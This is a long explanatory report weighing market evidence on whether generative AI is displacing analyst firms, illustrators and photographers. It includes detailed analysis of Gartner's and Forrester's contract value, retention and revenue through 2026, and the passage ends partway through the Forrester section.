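# Is Generative AI Reducing Demand for Analyst Firms, Illustrators and Photographers? What the Market Evidence Shows

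## What it would mean for AI to replace analysts, illustrators and photographers

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other media in response to a written request. It reached the general public in 2022, when image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion opened to ordinary users and OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November. Tools that search the web and write research reports from what they find came into wide use in 2025.

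Generative AI now produces things that some people and companies sell. Research-advisory firms such as Gartner and Forrester sell businesses research on technology and management, along with access to the analysts who write it. Illustrators and photographers sell pictures. Since 2022, many observers have taken falling share prices at the research firms, lost freelance work and weak hiring of artists as signs that AI is replacing all three. Whether they are right depends on what counts as replacement and on what else was affecting the same customers in those years.

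### What the three sell

In Forrester's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), chief executive George Colony explains that a company signs a contract giving a set number of its executives access to Forrester's research. They read it online or ask the firm's AI tool questions, and when they want advice they book a 30- or 50-minute session with an analyst. Forrester's analysts held more than 31,000 of these sessions in 2025. The firm also runs events and sells consulting, and it relies on clients renewing their contracts.

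Gartner sells much the same things on a larger scale. Its 2025 revenue was about $6.5 billion, of which Gartner's *2025 Annual Report* attributes $5.07 billion to subscriptions, $645 million to conferences and $552 million to consulting. The company's preferred measure is contract value, the annual value of all subscription contracts in force on a given date. More than 75% of its subscription contracts run for several years, so a client who decides today to replace Gartner with an AI tool may keep paying for a year or two before the loss appears in Gartner's accounts.

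Illustrators mostly make pictures that clients commission for a particular use. The illustrator usually keeps the copyright and, according to the British Copyright Council's *Illustrations*, licenses the picture for a defined use, such as a book cover, for a set period and in a set territory. Of 342 illustrators who described their pricing for Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (2026), 174 charged a fee per project, 96 mixed several methods, 41 used a day rate and 31 priced mainly on licensing.

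Photographers also earn money from commissions and licensing, but in different proportions. *Rights and Interests of Photographers* (Doran and Skurczynska, 2022) lists commissioned shoots for companies, advertisers and the press, private shoots such as weddings and portraits, and the licensing of existing pictures, directly or through picture libraries. AIGA's *Use of photography* (2023), written for designers who hire photographers, explains that photographers sell permission to use a photograph in particular circumstances and keep the rights to all other uses.

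AI tools compete far more directly with some of these products than with others. They can write a market overview or generate a stock image of two people shaking hands, but they cannot host a conference or photograph a wedding. So a fall in a trade's income from one product is weak evidence about the rest of its income.

### Substitution and complementarity

AI substitutes for a service when customers use it instead of buying that service. It complements a service when it makes the service more valuable, so that customers buy more of it. In *AI and jobs*, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) give self-checkout machines and cashiers as an example of substitution, and autopilots and pilots as an example of complementarity.

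Few jobs fall entirely on one side, because a job consists of many tasks. In the model that most economists of automation use, a firm gives each task to whichever is cheaper, the worker or the machine, but needs all the tasks done to have something to sell. A machine that takes over one task can therefore make the person who does the others more productive. Freelancers describe both effects. Of 30 Bangladeshi platform workers interviewed for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), 21 used generative AI, 16 thought it was replacing human work, and 13 did both. One designer said that AI now takes at most 15 minutes to make a logo that once took three to five days. That speed benefits designers who still get orders but threatens those waiting for work.

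Exposure, a weaker notion than either, is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI tools could do or speed up. Researchers usually measure it by working out which of the occupation's tasks, as listed in the US government database O\*NET, a language model could affect. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that such measures capture what is technically feasible but leave out the economic, legal and social factors that decide whether anyone adopts the tool. The measures also do not show whether demand will rise or fall, since an occupation can score high whether AI automates its work or assists the worker. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites work in which demand fell in occupations prone to automation and rose in those where AI mainly assists the worker.

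### How cheaper production can enlarge a market

A tool that cuts the labour in each picture can still leave illustrators with more work if the lower price increases demand enough. Suppose a tool doubles the number of pictures an illustrator can make in a day, and competition halves the price. If clients then order more than twice as many pictures, illustrators work more days in total, but if clients order only 50% more, total days worked fall by a quarter.

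The price elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If output per worker rises by a factor of *A* while the price falls by the same factor and *e* stays constant, the labour needed is multiplied by *A* to the power (*e* − 1). If output per worker doubles (*A* = 2), the labour needed rises by about 41% when *e* = 1.5 and falls by about 29% when *e* = 0.5.

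Manufacturing has seen both outcomes. James Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) showed that the textile, steel and car industries added jobs through many decades of rapid productivity growth before they began to shed them. In the working-paper version, he explains that demand was highly elastic at first and later became inelastic. For example, a household with only two shirts buys more as shirts get cheaper, until it has as many as it wants.

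Bessen's mechanism carries over to pictures and research only where producing more of them still takes illustrators or analysts. The mill needed weavers for each extra yard of cloth, but a marketing manager who types a request into an image generator needs no illustrator. The market for pictures can then grow greatly while the market for illustrators shrinks.

### Quantity, price, earnings and jobs can part company

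"Demand is falling" can mean that customers buy fewer units, that they pay less for each, that people in the trade earn less, or that fewer people work in it. These do not always move together. In *Expertise* (2025), MIT economists David Autor and Neil Thompson illustrate this with two office jobs that computers transformed. Their figures cover the United States, with pay adjusted for inflation.

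| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did many routine tasks and would have had similar exposure scores. Accounting software automated the easy part, filing and arithmetic, and left reconciliation and problem-solving. Fewer people qualified for the remaining work, and those who did earned more. Inventory systems automated the hard part, tracking and pricing, and left counting and stocking. Almost anyone could do that work, so more people came in and pay fell. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They concede that there may be a simpler explanation for the accounting clerks' case, which is that firms had all the bookkeeping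 they wanted once it became efficient.

If each clerk's hours stayed constant, the total pay of accounting clerks fell by only about 5% while the number of jobs fell by nearly a third. Someone tracking only spending would have missed most of the decline in employment.

The effect on illustrators depends on which part of their job image generators automate. If they automate drawing, people without that skill can sell pictures, prices drop and the number of sellers may well rise. Thompson told MIT Sloan that satellite navigation had this effect on taxi driving, lowering wages and bringing in many more drivers. If image generators mostly automate clean-up and routine variations, skilled illustrators could end up fewer and better paid. How many people keep offering their work at a lower price depends on the supply elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity offered changes when the price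 changes by one percent.

Demand can also fall by one measure and rise by another within a single company. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of enterprises subscribing to Gartner's research fell from 15,200 to 13,300, while contract value rose from $4.4 billion to $5.2 billion, so the average client was paying about a third more. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), by researchers at Upwork and OpenAI, found that AI-related job posts on the freelance marketplace Upwork had fixed budgets about 52% larger than other posts in the same line of work and month, a difference that a count of posts would miss. Both companies have a commercial interest in this finding. It also compares two kinds of post, so it doesn't show whether total spending on freelancers rose or fell.

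### Rival explanations

Anyone who blames AI for a fall in one of these trades has to deal with four other candidates.

The first difficulty is separating the effect of AI from that of the business cycle. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, a few months before image generators spread and eight months before ChatGPT was released. When borrowing costs rise, companies look for spending they can easily postpone, such as advertising pictures and outside advice. About 60% of the illustrators who answered Creative Boom's question on AI said it had affected their work or income in the past year, but the magazine says it cannot tell whether AI is pulling illustrators' rates down or "a slow year is making AI the scapegoat".

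A slowdown may also be confined to one group of customers. Gartner attributes more than three percentage points of lost contract-value growth in 2025 to spending cuts by the US federal government. Technology vendors, which account for a little under a quarter of contract value, had an earlier slump that Gartner attributed to higher interest rates, layoffs and changes in venture capital funding. Gartner dated the low point of that slump to early 2024.

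A firm's own decisions can also lower its revenue. Forrester had recently finished moving clients to a new subscription product, and in 2026 it left strategy consulting and began to overhaul its events. Gartner sold its Digital Markets business early in 2026. In the second quarter of that year, Gartner (2026) reported total revenue of $1,676 million, down slightly from $1,686 million a year earlier, although subscription revenue grew by 2%. The main reason for the fall was a line labelled "Other", which went from $56 million to nothing. But a firm may drop a business because AI has weakened it, so AI may still be partly responsible for revenue lost through such decisions.

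Some declines predate generative AI. Doran and Skurczynska warned in 2022 that royalty-free licences, which let a client reuse a picture many times, can lower the market value of pictures in the long run. They also cited a 2019 survey in which photo businesses lost an average of 25% of their licensing revenue to unlicensed online copying. One illustrator told Creative Boom that rates had not changed in twenty-five years.

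These causes can also combine with AI. A client whose budget has just shrunk is more likely to try a free image generator, and the cycle and the technology then both contribute to the lost commission.

### Estimating what would have happened without AI

The effect of AI is the difference between what happened to sales, jobs or pay and what would have happened without generative AI. Researchers have to estimate the latter, called the counterfactual, because nobody can observe it. Any of the four rival causes becomes a confounder when it acts at the same time as AI and could produce the same fall. For share prices, researchers try to remove confounders by computing the abnormal return, the part of a price move that the market's or industry's movement that day does not explain. For jobs and commissions, they usually use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a less affected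 group from the change in an affected one.

In a hypothetical example, a freelance site has 100 illustration posts a month before image generators arrive and 70 a year later. Over the same period, monthly posts in a comparison trade that AI barely affects fall from 100 to 90. Assuming illustration posts would also have fallen to 90 without AI, the estimated effect of AI is (70 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −20, or 20 of the 30 lost posts.

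This kind of comparison depends on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The best-known study of this kind, by David Card and Alan Krueger (1994), compared fast-food employment in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage in April 1992, with employment in neighbouring Pennsylvania. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025), which uses the case as its example, says that researchers rarely validate the parallel-trends assumption and often argue about it. According to *Beyond Pretrends* (2026), the assumption can fail either because the groups were already changing at different speeds or because something affected only one of them after the event.

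The method can also fail, less obviously, when clients move their budgets into the comparison group. Suppose that without AI both trades in the example would have fallen to 85 posts, but clients who saved money on illustration spent some of it on five extra posts in the comparison trade, bringing it to 90. AI has then cost illustration 15 posts and the site as a whole only 10, but the method still estimates a loss of 20 in illustration. If AI had instead hurt the comparison trade, the estimate would be too small.

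A pre-trend is a gap between the two groups that was already changing before the event. If illustration posts had dropped from 110 to 100 in the year before the generators appeared, while comparison posts held steady, a continuation of that decline could account for half of the estimated 20.

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly US unemployment-insurance claims from 2015 to 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in each occupational group. They compared this risk with AI exposure scores, which ranged from 0.07 for construction to 0.74 for computing. More exposed groups normally have a lower risk of unemployment, but their advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and their risk levelled off after the launch. A model that dated the AI effect to November 2022 and ignored interest rates produced a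 large, highly significant effect of exposure. That effect was no longer significant once the model allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates.

This is strong evidence against treating ChatGPT's launch as a clean experiment, but weaker evidence that AI did no harm. Interest rates stayed high for much of the period after the launch, so their effects are hard to separate from AI's, and the risk for computing workers did rise afterwards in a few states, including California and Washington. Insurance claims also cover only people who have lost a job and can claim benefits, so they usually exclude freelance illustrators who lose their commissions.

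## Gartner's sales of research subscriptions, 2025 to 2026

Company accounts measure demand more directly than unemployment claims do, because they record what clients have agreed to pay. Gartner's are especially useful because the firm publishes its contract value every quarter and has sometimes also reported it excluding the US federal government, the client that cut back most in 2025.

Contract value is annualized, according to Gartner's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter, so a three-year contract worth $600,000 counts as $200,000. Gartner measures growth against the same date a year earlier and converts both totals at the same exchange rates, so a weaker dollar does not inflate growth. Contract value also changes before revenue does, because Gartner books revenue gradually over the life of each contract. Profit is a poorer guide to demand. Gartner's earnings per share rose by a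 third in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because the firm had cut costs and bought back shares.

When a client drops a contract, the loss lowers year-on-year growth for four quarters and then leaves the comparison. Growth then rises again, which can mislead because it happens even if nobody has bought anything more.

Gartner's contract value was growing at about 7% a year in the first quarter of 2025. Growth slowed to 1% by the end of that year. In the latest figures, for the third quarter of 2026, growth had recovered to 2.5% and contract value was $5.3 billion (Griffin, 2026, *Gartner (NYSE: IT) raises its full-year outlook*).

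| Quarter | Growth in contract value over the year | Growth without US federal contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Second, 2025 | 5% | about 6% |
| Third, 2025 | 3.0% | about 6% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 1% | about 4% (estimate) |
| First, 2026 | 1.0% | a little over 3% (estimate) |
| Second, 2026 | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Third, 2026 | 2.5% | a little over 3% (estimate) |

The estimate for the end of 2025 adds back the roughly three percentage points of growth that Gartner says it lost to federal cuts that year. The two estimates for 2026 have to be calculated using the federal contracts.

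### The federal contracts

In 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme, the Department of Government Efficiency, made it harder for federal agencies to buy or renew Gartner's research. In the *FQ2 2025 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2025), Gartner's chief executive, Gene Hall, called this the firm's largest difficulty of the second quarter. Nearly all the federal contracts came up for renewal that year. According to the *FQ3 2025 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2025), agencies had decided on more than 85% of them by the end of September, and Gartner had kept about 46% of their dollar value.

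Gartner had also lost much of its federal business in the year to that date. Total contract value rose 3.0%, from about $4.85 billion to $5.0 billion. Excluding federal contracts, which made up $165 million of the newer total, it rose about 5.7%, from roughly $4.57 billion to $4.835 billion. Federal contracts had therefore been worth about $280 million a year earlier, the difference between the two earlier totals, and about $115 million of that, or two-fifths, had gone. Federal agencies had accounted for less than 6% of contract value, yet their cuts removed nearly half of the growth Gartner would otherwise have reported.

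Gartner reported that its contract value excluding federal contracts grew 3.3% in the year to June 2026. Total contract value rose from $5,196 million to $5,283 million over that year, and federal contracts were worth about $200 million at the start of it. If everything else grew by 3.3%, about $120 million of federal contracts remained. That is consistent with the 46% renewal rate, which gives $129 million when applied to $280 million.

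The table's estimates for the first and third quarters of 2026 assume that federal contracts stayed near $120 million. Hall told investors in August 2026 that contract value from government clients had begun to rise again (Gartner, 2026), so the error from this assumption is probably small.

Contract value growth rose from 1.0% to 1.7% in the second quarter of 2026 and later reached 2.5%. In the second-quarter release, Gartner (2026) quoted Hall as saying that growth had "accelerated again". Nearly all of the acceleration came from federal losses leaving the year-on-year comparison, as growth outside the federal business stayed a little above 3% throughout.

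Growth outside Gartner's federal business matters most for judging whether AI is replacing analysts. Federal agencies cut their subscriptions under political pressure, and very probably would have done so without chatbots. Most of the other contracts were with companies, which could drop their subscriptions if they found an AI tool good enough. Growth outside the federal business fell from about 6% in the summer of 2025 to 3.3% in the summer of 2026. It stayed positive, but many multi-year contracts had not yet come up for renewal since AI research tools became common.

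Other governments also affect this measure slightly. Contract value fell in Canada and Australia too, which together account for around 6% of the total. Hall blamed new Canadian procurement rules, some reluctance in Canada's public sector to buy from American firms, and an Australian election that froze purchasing for a few months.

### Tariffs and slower decisions

Gartner's other main explanation was tariffs. Craig Safian, the chief financial officer, estimated in August 2025 that 35% to 40% of contract value came from industries that tariffs affected. He meant industries in the United States and its major trading partners that depend heavily on imports and exports, and conceded that the definition was imperfect. Hall said companies feared they could not pass the cost of tariffs on to customers, so they cut spending everywhere, and purchases that a chief information officer would normally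 approve went up to the chief financial officer or the chief executive. He said Gartner had seen the same behaviour in the 2009 recession and the pandemic.

In November 2025 Safian said that industries not affected by tariffs were growing about two percentage points faster than the others. If the affected industries made up 40% of contract value and the whole non-federal business grew by 5.7%, then the affected industries grew by about 4.5% and the rest by about 6.5%. If the affected industries had grown as fast as the rest, total growth would have been 0.8 of a point higher. This direct effect is close to Gartner's own estimate of at least one point, but small compared with the gap between 6% and the double-digit growth that the company treats as normal.

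Hall replied that many companies that pay no tariffs sell to companies that do, and that these suppliers had also begun to require senior approval for small purchases. This may well be true, but it makes the tariff explanation hard to refute, because any cautious client can then be counted as affected by tariffs. Joshua Chan, an analyst at the bank UBS, asked Hall how sure he was that clients weren't just pulling back and blaming tariffs. Hall answered that Gartner asks clients and its own salespeople why it won or lost every deal. Safian added that he would not attribute the whole slowdown to tariffs.

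Management also argued that demand had not fallen and that deals were only taking longer to close. It cited its pipeline, the possible sales its staff were working on, which was up by double-digit percentages in both August and November 2025. New business still fell, and excluding federal contracts it was about 4% lower in the third quarter than a year earlier.

Growth outside the federal business slowed between the summer of 2025 and the summer of 2026. If approvals had only taken three months longer in 2025 than in 2024, deals delayed in the summer of 2025 would have closed long before the summer of 2026, and growth would have picked up. So either approvals kept getting slower, or many of those deals never closed. In August 2026 Hall was still describing delayed decisions and escalated approvals, which he now blamed on persistent economic and geopolitical pressure on budgets.

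### The forecast of August 2025

Gartner made its explanation testable by attaching numbers to it. Safian expected contract value to be growing at a low to mid single-digit rate by the end of 2025, and he listed what would lift it in 2026. He used basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point:

- around 200 from the end of federal losses, with no net growth in federal business
- at least 100 from clients in tariff-affected industries returning to normal planning
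- another 100 from technology vendors, whose spending was still recovering from the earlier slump
- 100 to 200 from Gartner's own improvements in research, sales and client service, including its new AI tool

These add up to five or six percentage points. Safian concluded that growth would reach at least the high single digits in 2026 and return to double digits from 2027. In November 2025 he repeated the forecast and said he was highly confident in all four parts. In the February release of Gartner's full-year results (Gartner, 2026), Hall said he expected growth to accelerate through 2026 but gave no rate.

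Growth was 2.5% by the third quarter of 2026. The drag from federal losses eased as forecast, from more than three points at the end of 2025 to about one point by September 2026, which restored roughly two points of growth. The other three recoveries in the forecast should have added three or four points together, but growth outside the federal business fell by about one point over those nine months.

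Safian also argued that about 5,000 salespeople could produce high single-digit growth even if each brought in less than the historical $110,000 to $120,000 of net new contract value a year. In June 2026 Gartner had 4,874 salespeople, and its non-federal contract value had risen by about $165 million in twelve months. That is about $34,000 per salesperson, less than a third of the historical rate.

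The fourth quarter is Gartner's biggest for sales, so the year may end somewhat better, but contract value is running about five percentage points below the forecast, or more than $250 million a year. That shortfall would measure the effect of AI only if the forecast were a good estimate of what would have happened without AI. Gartner made the forecast for investors, when it had every reason to sound hopeful, and the forecast depended on four recoveries happening at once. The shortfall is better treated as a generous upper limit on AI's effect on subscriptions over the period.

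Several other causes could explain much of the gap. Clients' budgets may have stayed tight for reasons unrelated to tariffs or technology. Gartner also had 3% fewer salespeople in June 2026 than a year earlier, although Safian had said in November that he would expand the sales force as growth returned. Fewer salespeople sell fewer subscriptions, but a company also hires fewer of them when sales are poor, so the smaller sales force is partly a result of weak sales. Small technology vendors also kept going out of business or losing their funding, which according to Safian explains most of the fall in the number of client enterprises.

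AI could also have reduced subscriptions without replacing any analyst. Gartner sells licences to individual executives, so a client that uses AI to operate with fewer managers might need fewer licences. Toni Kaplan of Morgan Stanley raised this possibility in November 2025. Hall replied that a company that lays off staff still has a finance chief and a head of cybersecurity, who are the people who buy from Gartner. This argument is reasonable for the top of an organisation but less so for the two or three levels below, where Gartner also sells.

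### Clients who stayed and spent less

Gartner publishes two renewal rates for each of its sales divisions, and these show where the weakness was. One division covers technology users and vendors, and the other covers functions such as finance, human resources, legal and supply chain. Client retention is the share of last year's client enterprises that are still clients. Wallet retention is the current contract value of those remaining clients divided by the contract value of all clients a year ago, so it also reflects how much the remaining clients spend.

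| | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology division: client retention | 84% | 85% |
| Technology division: wallet retention | 99% | 97% |
| Business functions division: client retention | 87% | 86% |
| Business functions division: wallet retention | 104% | 99% |

Clients left at almost the same rate as before, but those who stayed spent less, which Gartner says caused most of the fall in wallet retention. The modest growth in contract value came mainly from new clients. Hall had said in November 2025 that Gartner had suffered most in selling more to existing clients, and that it might now lose a licence where it would once have sold an extra one.

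Federal cuts probably explain most of the drop in the technology division, which held most of the federal contracts. They explain much less of the drop in the other division, where growth fell from 9% in June 2025 to 3.3% a year later. In September 2025, with the federal losses well under way, the cuts were taking only about 1.6 points off that division's growth. This division also has more clients in tariff-affected industries, because supply-chain executives are among its largest groups of buyers. Tariffs could therefore account for some of the slowdown, although Hall said in November 2025 that those clients were finding it much easier to make decisions.

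Gartner raised its prices by about 3.5% on 1 November 2025, a normal increase for the firm, and Hall said few clients object. If that increase had reached most contracts by June 2026, it would account for all of the 3.3% growth outside the federal business, and clients were buying about the same amount of research as a year earlier or slightly less. Some clients may not have been paying the new price by then, because a multi-year contract signed in 2024 may keep the old price until renewal. Even so, the amount of research that companies buy from Gartner is very unlikely to have grown by more than 1% or 2%, and it may not have grown at all.

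AI could have contributed to that without causing any client to leave. A company with six licences that has to cut costs would probably drop the one whose users can get tolerable answers from a chatbot, and it would remain a Gartner client. This would look the same in the accounts as an ordinary budget cut, since the client might have dropped the licence anyway.

### Gartner's case against substitution

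In August 2025 Jason Haas of Wells Fargo asked what share of departing clients said they were using a public language model instead. Hall replied that Gartner records this as one possible reason for a loss and that the number was "essentially unmeasurable". Three months later he told another analyst that clients weighed AI against Gartner in a very small number of deals.

This is real evidence, because few companies log a reason for every sale won or lost. It would be hard to reconcile with clients cancelling in large numbers to use ChatGPT, but it is weaker evidence against slower substitution. The log would record the client in the example above as a budget cut, and it would miss a company that uses an AI tool and never contacts Gartner. The reasons also come through salespeople and departing customers, and "we have no budget" is easy for a customer to tell a supplier. Both answers date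 from 2025, when AI research tools were new and much less capable than they are now.

Hall argues that clients will keep paying because Gartner has information that AI tools cannot find on the public web. He cites more than 500,000 conversations a year with executives at client companies, 27,000 briefings from technology vendors, and the firm's own surveys. In August 2026 he also cited databases of the prices companies pay, and cost benchmarks that let a client compare its spending with that of similar companies. He adds that clients use Gartner for multi-year projects, such as building a cybersecurity department, rather than to answer single questions.

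Hall is an interested party, but parts of the argument are convincing. No public page lists what a few hundred similar companies paid for the same software, and a client about to sign a large contract would pay to know. The argument is much weaker for the rest of Gartner's library. A market overview or an explanation of a new technology draws heavily on public material, so a client who subscribes mostly for those has a cheaper option. Hall's figures on how much private information Gartner collects do not show how much of the subscription price clients pay for it.

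Hall also presents AI as a source of demand. It is the topic clients ask about most, and by November 2025 Gartner had published more than 6,000 documents on it and catalogued more than 1,000 uses. About a third of the nearly 600 sessions at its main technology conference that autumn dealt with AI. In this sense AI complements Gartner's research, because it creates uncertainty that leads clients to seek advice. But a subscriber who asks about AI instead of cloud computing pays Gartner nothing extra. Interest in AI raises revenue only if it brings in new clients or persuades existing ones to keep or add licences, and the renewal figures do not yet show much sign that it is persuading existing clients.

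Conferences, which AI cannot easily imitate, did better. Their revenue rose 15% in the second quarter of 2026, although attendance fell 1%. The increase came mainly from exhibitors, the vendors who pay to meet buyers. Consulting revenue fell 9%, which Gartner attributed mainly to commercial clients in Japan and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The company did not name AI as a cause of either change.

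Gartner's own AI product, AskGartner, answers clients' questions using only the firm's research and links to the documents behind each answer. Hall said it had been in development for almost two years by August 2025, and Gartner (2025) announced in November that the trial launch was complete. Every licensed user now has it at no extra charge, so it can increase contract value only indirectly, by making clients use the research more and renew more often. Hall reported that it increased use of the research. Client engagement, a company measure covering reading and conversations with analysts, was also higher in mid-2026 than a year earlier.

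The increase has not yet led to higher renewal rates. Clients were no more likely to stay in June 2026 than in June 2025, before most of them had the tool, and those who stayed spent less. They might have spent even less without AskGartner, so this does not prove that it failed. But the tool may also reduce sales, because finding and summarising documents quickly lets one licence holder do the reading for several colleagues, which makes the extra licences easier to give up.

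AI has had a more visible effect on supply than on demand. By November 2025 the amount published per analyst was up 31% in a year, and the average time to publish was down 75%. If clients buy about the same quantity of research, higher output per analyst gives Gartner a reason to employ fewer analysts or to give clients more for the same money. It has done the second, with 18% more documents in its library in August 2026. Its total workforce fell 8% to 19,285 in the year to June 2026. The largest reductions were in the research business and in Digital Markets, which Gartner sold during the year, but the company does not say how many of those who left were analysts.

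### Digital Markets

Digital Markets ran three websites, Capterra, GetApp and Software Advice, where small businesses compare software. Gartner sold it in February 2026 to G2, which runs a competing review site. Hall explained the business to investors with the example of a funeral home manager who needs software but is no expert on it, while the companies that make such software struggle to find funeral homes. The websites helped the manager choose and connected the vendors with likely buyers. Visitors read the reviews for free and vendors paid for the connection, so revenue depended on how many people visited and how much vendors would pay to reach them.

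In August 2025 Safian said that shifts in traffic were affecting this revenue, and his forecast assumed that recent unfavorable trends in traffic and pricing would continue. Revenue was $66 million in the first quarter of 2025, $56 million in the second and $50 million in the fourth, which was 22% less than a year earlier. The unit's gross contribution, roughly its revenue less its direct costs, fell less in the fourth quarter, by 8% to $16 million. Gartner (2026) reported revenue of $19 million for the first quarter of 2026, but that covers only the weeks before the sale.

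In the third quarter of 2025, Gartner wrote off $150 million of goodwill on the unit it later sold to G2. Goodwill is the part of an acquisition's price above the value of the identifiable assets, and a company must write it down when it no longer expects the business to earn enough to justify it. G2 paid about $105 million, net of the cash transferred with the business, which was less than six months' revenue at the 2025 rate of about $230 million a year. Gartner recorded a $5.4 million gain on the sale because the earlier write-down had lowered the unit's book value.

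This is probably a clearer case of substitution than the subscriptions. A chatbot can use public web pages, including reviews on sites like these, to tell the manager of a small funeral home which booking software would suit the business. The manager has no contract with the site and can switch to a chatbot at any time, so a loss of visitors shows up in the accounts within weeks, whereas a Gartner subscriber may be committed for another two years. The site also earns nothing from a reader who gets the answer elsewhere, even if the answer came from its own reviews.

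A comparison within Gartner supports the same conclusion. Digital Markets lost more than a fifth of its revenue while subscriptions from non-federal clients kept growing, though both faced the same economy and tariffs. The comparison is rough, because large companies buy the subscriptions, while Digital Markets' websites depended on small businesses and software vendors' marketing budgets. Many smaller vendors were short of money in these years, and a vendor that loses its funding stops paying for introductions whether or not people use chatbots.

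Gartner has not blamed AI in its accounts. It attributes the write-down to "ongoing weakness in the market" and to changes in its internal organisation, which led it to lower its long-term earnings forecast. Search engines can also send fewer visitors to a site by changing how they rank pages. A count of visits by source would show whether the missing visitors used to arrive from search engines. Traffic data from competing review sites would also help, because a simultaneous fall across all of them would rule out causes peculiar to Gartner.

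Even if AI did take these visitors, that is only limited evidence about the rest of Gartner's business. Digital Markets supplied about 3.5% of the company's 2025 revenue, and it sold introductions to buyers, not analysts' judgement. The most similar subscriptions are those used mainly to look things up.

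## Forrester and other sellers of research and business information

Gartner's accounts alone cannot show whether its clients became cautious for reasons that affected every research firm or only Gartner. If AI were making analysts' research less valuable, or if executives everywhere had less money, rivals selling the same kind of research should also have slowed. A badly handled product launch should affect only the firm responsible.

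Forrester is a close match for Gartner because it sells similar subscriptions to similar executives, though it has about one-seventeenth of Gartner's research revenue. But AI and tight budgets affect every firm, so a fall at both companies would not show whether AI or budgets caused it. The two firms also compete, so a client who leaves Forrester for Gartner makes Forrester look weaker and Gartner look stronger than the market as a whole.

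Any effect of AI on demand should show up sooner at Forrester than at Gartner because Forrester's contracts are shorter. They generally run for 12 or 24 months, according to Forrester's quarterly filing for June 2026, while most of Gartner's run for several years. Every Forrester client on a 12-month contract, and most on 24-month contracts, had at least one chance to leave between the spread of AI research tools in 2025 and September 2026.

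### Revenue and contract value since 2021

Forrester's revenue peaked at $538 million in 2022 and fell 26% to $397 million in 2025. The table gives revenue in millions of dollars and staff numbers at the end of each period. The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from Forrester's results for 2022, those for 2023 from Forrester (2024), those for 2024 and 2025 from Forrester (2026), and the half-year figures from Forrester's *Form 8-K* (2026).

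| Period | Research | Consulting | Events | Total | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 325 | 156 | 13 | 494 | 1,781 |
| 2022 | 354 | 153 | 31 | 538 | 2,033 |
| 2023 | 334 | 118 | 28 | 481 | 1,744 |
| 2024 | 317 | 97 | 18 | 432 | 1,571 |
| 2025 | 296 | 88 | 13 | 397 | 1,474 |
| First half of 2025 | 146 | 45 | 10 | 202 | 1,465 |
| First half of 2026 | 139 | 39 | 8 | 186 | 1,361 |

The 26% overstates the fall in demand for analysts' research. Between 2022 and 2025, research revenue fell 17%, consulting revenue 42% and events revenue 57%. Consulting revenue fell by more dollars than research revenue, although it was less than half as large in 2022.

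Contract value isolates the subscriptions better. Forrester (2026) announced in October that its contract value was $281.9 million at the end of September 2026, down 3.5% in a year. Forrester defines the measure much as Gartner does, and its two retention rates are also comparable to Gartner's. Contract value today is what last year's clients now pay plus what new clients pay, so the retention rates can be used to split growth into those two parts. If wallet retention is 89% and contract value has fallen 3%, new clients must have added about 8% of the earlier total.

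| Year to | Growth in contract value | Client retention | Wallet retention | Added by new clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 15% | 78% | 102% | 13 points |
| December 2022 | 3% | 74% | 94% | 9 points |
| December 2023 | −4% | 73% | 87% | 9 points |
| December 2024 | about −6% | 73% | 89% | about 5 points |
| December 2025 | −6% | 77% | 87% | 7 points |
| June 2026 | −3% | 77% | 89% | 8 points |

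The 2021 retention rates come from the *Q4 2021 Forrester Research Inc Earnings Call*. The 2024 growth figure is approximate because Forrester has since changed the exchange rates it uses.

In the year to June 2026, the total value of existing clients' contracts fell from $293 million to about $261 million, and new clients brought in about $23 million. By the same arithmetic, about 415 client companies left and 380 joined. New clients paid about $60,000 a year on average, while the clients who stayed paid about $187,000. So Forrester is gaining almost as many clients as it loses, but the new clients' contracts are much smaller.

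### A slowdown that began before ChatGPT

Growth in Forrester's contract value had already halved before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was 7% at the end of September, according to the company's *Year-over-year total contract value increased by 7% to $353 million* (2022), down from 15% at the end of 2021. By the end of December 2022 it had fallen to 3%.

ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that quarter, and it could not yet search the web. Very few companies can have replaced a research subscription with it by then. Deferred revenue, which is money billed for services not yet delivered, had also fallen 17% over the year. ChatGPT therefore doesn't explain the slowdown in 2022, although AI may have added to the losses later.

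Some slowing was likely in any case, because the 15% growth in contract value was a record for the firm, according to Forrester's *Year-over-year total contract value up by 15% to $345.8 million* (2022). But a return to ordinary growth would not have lowered wallet retention from 102% to 94% in a year and then to 87%.

### The move to Forrester Decisions

Forrester's own explanation was its move to a new line of research subscriptions, Forrester Decisions, which it introduced in 2021. About a third of contract value had moved from older products by the end of 2022 and two-thirds by the end of 2023. Chief executive George Colony called 2024 the final year of the transition.

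A move like this can lose clients even if the new product is better, because it makes each one reconsider a subscription it might otherwise have renewed out of habit. In the November 2022 release, Colony warned that the firm's main measures might be volatile because it was converting clients faster. Three months later he blamed the economy and cancellations by clients on the older products. The timing of the losses fits this account. Forrester went from 2,778 clients at the end of 2022 to 1,942 two years later, losing more than 500 in 2024 alone.

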